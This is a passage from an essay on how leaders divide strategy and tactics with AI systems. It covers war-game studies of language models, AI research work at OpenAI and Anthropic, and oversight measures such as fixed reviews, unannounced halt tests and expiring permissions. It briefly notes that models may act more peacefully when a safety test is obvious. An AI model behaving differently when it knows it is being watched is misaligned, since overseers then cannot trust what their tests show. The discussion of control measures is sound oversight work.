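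A simulation can therefore make a model look too warlike if the game rewards aggression, or too peaceful if it is obviously a safety test. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play through the same situations. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) did give six models the same briefings and options as business students, but students are a poor guide to how heads of government behave. The results still give leaders good reason not to let a language model choose a strategy, and to be careful with its advice, because its answers may depend on a deadline, a language or a single sentence.

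### Research at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI laboratories are already trying a version of this division. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security, a news site, reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. By that measure, people at OpenAI were still taking part in the research as well as guiding it.

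Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. This figure measures who did the work under human supervision, not who chose it, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Both companies have an interest in appearing advanced and in control, and their claims about this division of work are self-reported.

A research director who reads the evidence and chooses a new direction is setting strategy, but one who picks three experiments from an AI's list of 20 has much less influence, even though the AI can't start anything without permission. A laboratory could tell which its directors are doing by recording how often they choose something no AI proposed and how often they reject the AI's top recommendation. If these rates fell, that would not prove people had lost control, because the AI's suggestions might be improving, but it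 would show that the directors' choices were adding less.

The division is also changing quickly. Rules that suited Claude's small role in February might have been badly out of date six months later.

### What the division needs

Leaders need to review the strategy on fixed dates, because otherwise they may look only when the system reports a problem. They can work out the longest safe interval from how much change they would accept and how fast the machine can cause it. If the bank's directors would accept a shift of two percentage points, and the agent can move a fifth of a point a week, they must meet at least every ten weeks. The agent's limits have to enforce that weekly maximum. Some events, such as a border incident or a sudden loss, should also trigger an immediate meeting.

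The directors also need some information that doesn't pass through the system carrying out the strategy. They could visit branches, read customer complaints and ask an outside auditor to examine a sample of loans. When they ask an AI for advice, they should ask more than once. If a model gives one answer 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, asking five times will produce both answers about 67 per cent of the time. A model from another developer may reveal more disagreement, though models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

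Leaders should test their power to halt the machines by ordering a real halt without warning the operators, timing how long the last machine takes to stop, and checking what else stops working. If the bank switches off its lending agent for a day and nobody in the branches remembers how to assess a loan, the directors will hesitate to switch the agent off in a crisis.

Leaders must also decide what machines do when they lose contact. Under mission command, soldiers keep working towards the commander's purpose when the radio fails. For machines, the right response depends on the task. A drone sent to attack should usually break off, but a gun defending a ship may have to keep operating.

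Tactical permissions should expire on a set date, or sooner if the strategy behind them changes. In January 1815, British and American armies fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. Machines can receive new orders much faster, but some may still miss them. If each machine needs a fresh permission every day, any that miss a new order will stop within a day. An enemy could stop the machines by jamming the renewals, so a defensive system may need permissions that last a week, while permission to attack could lapse after an hour.
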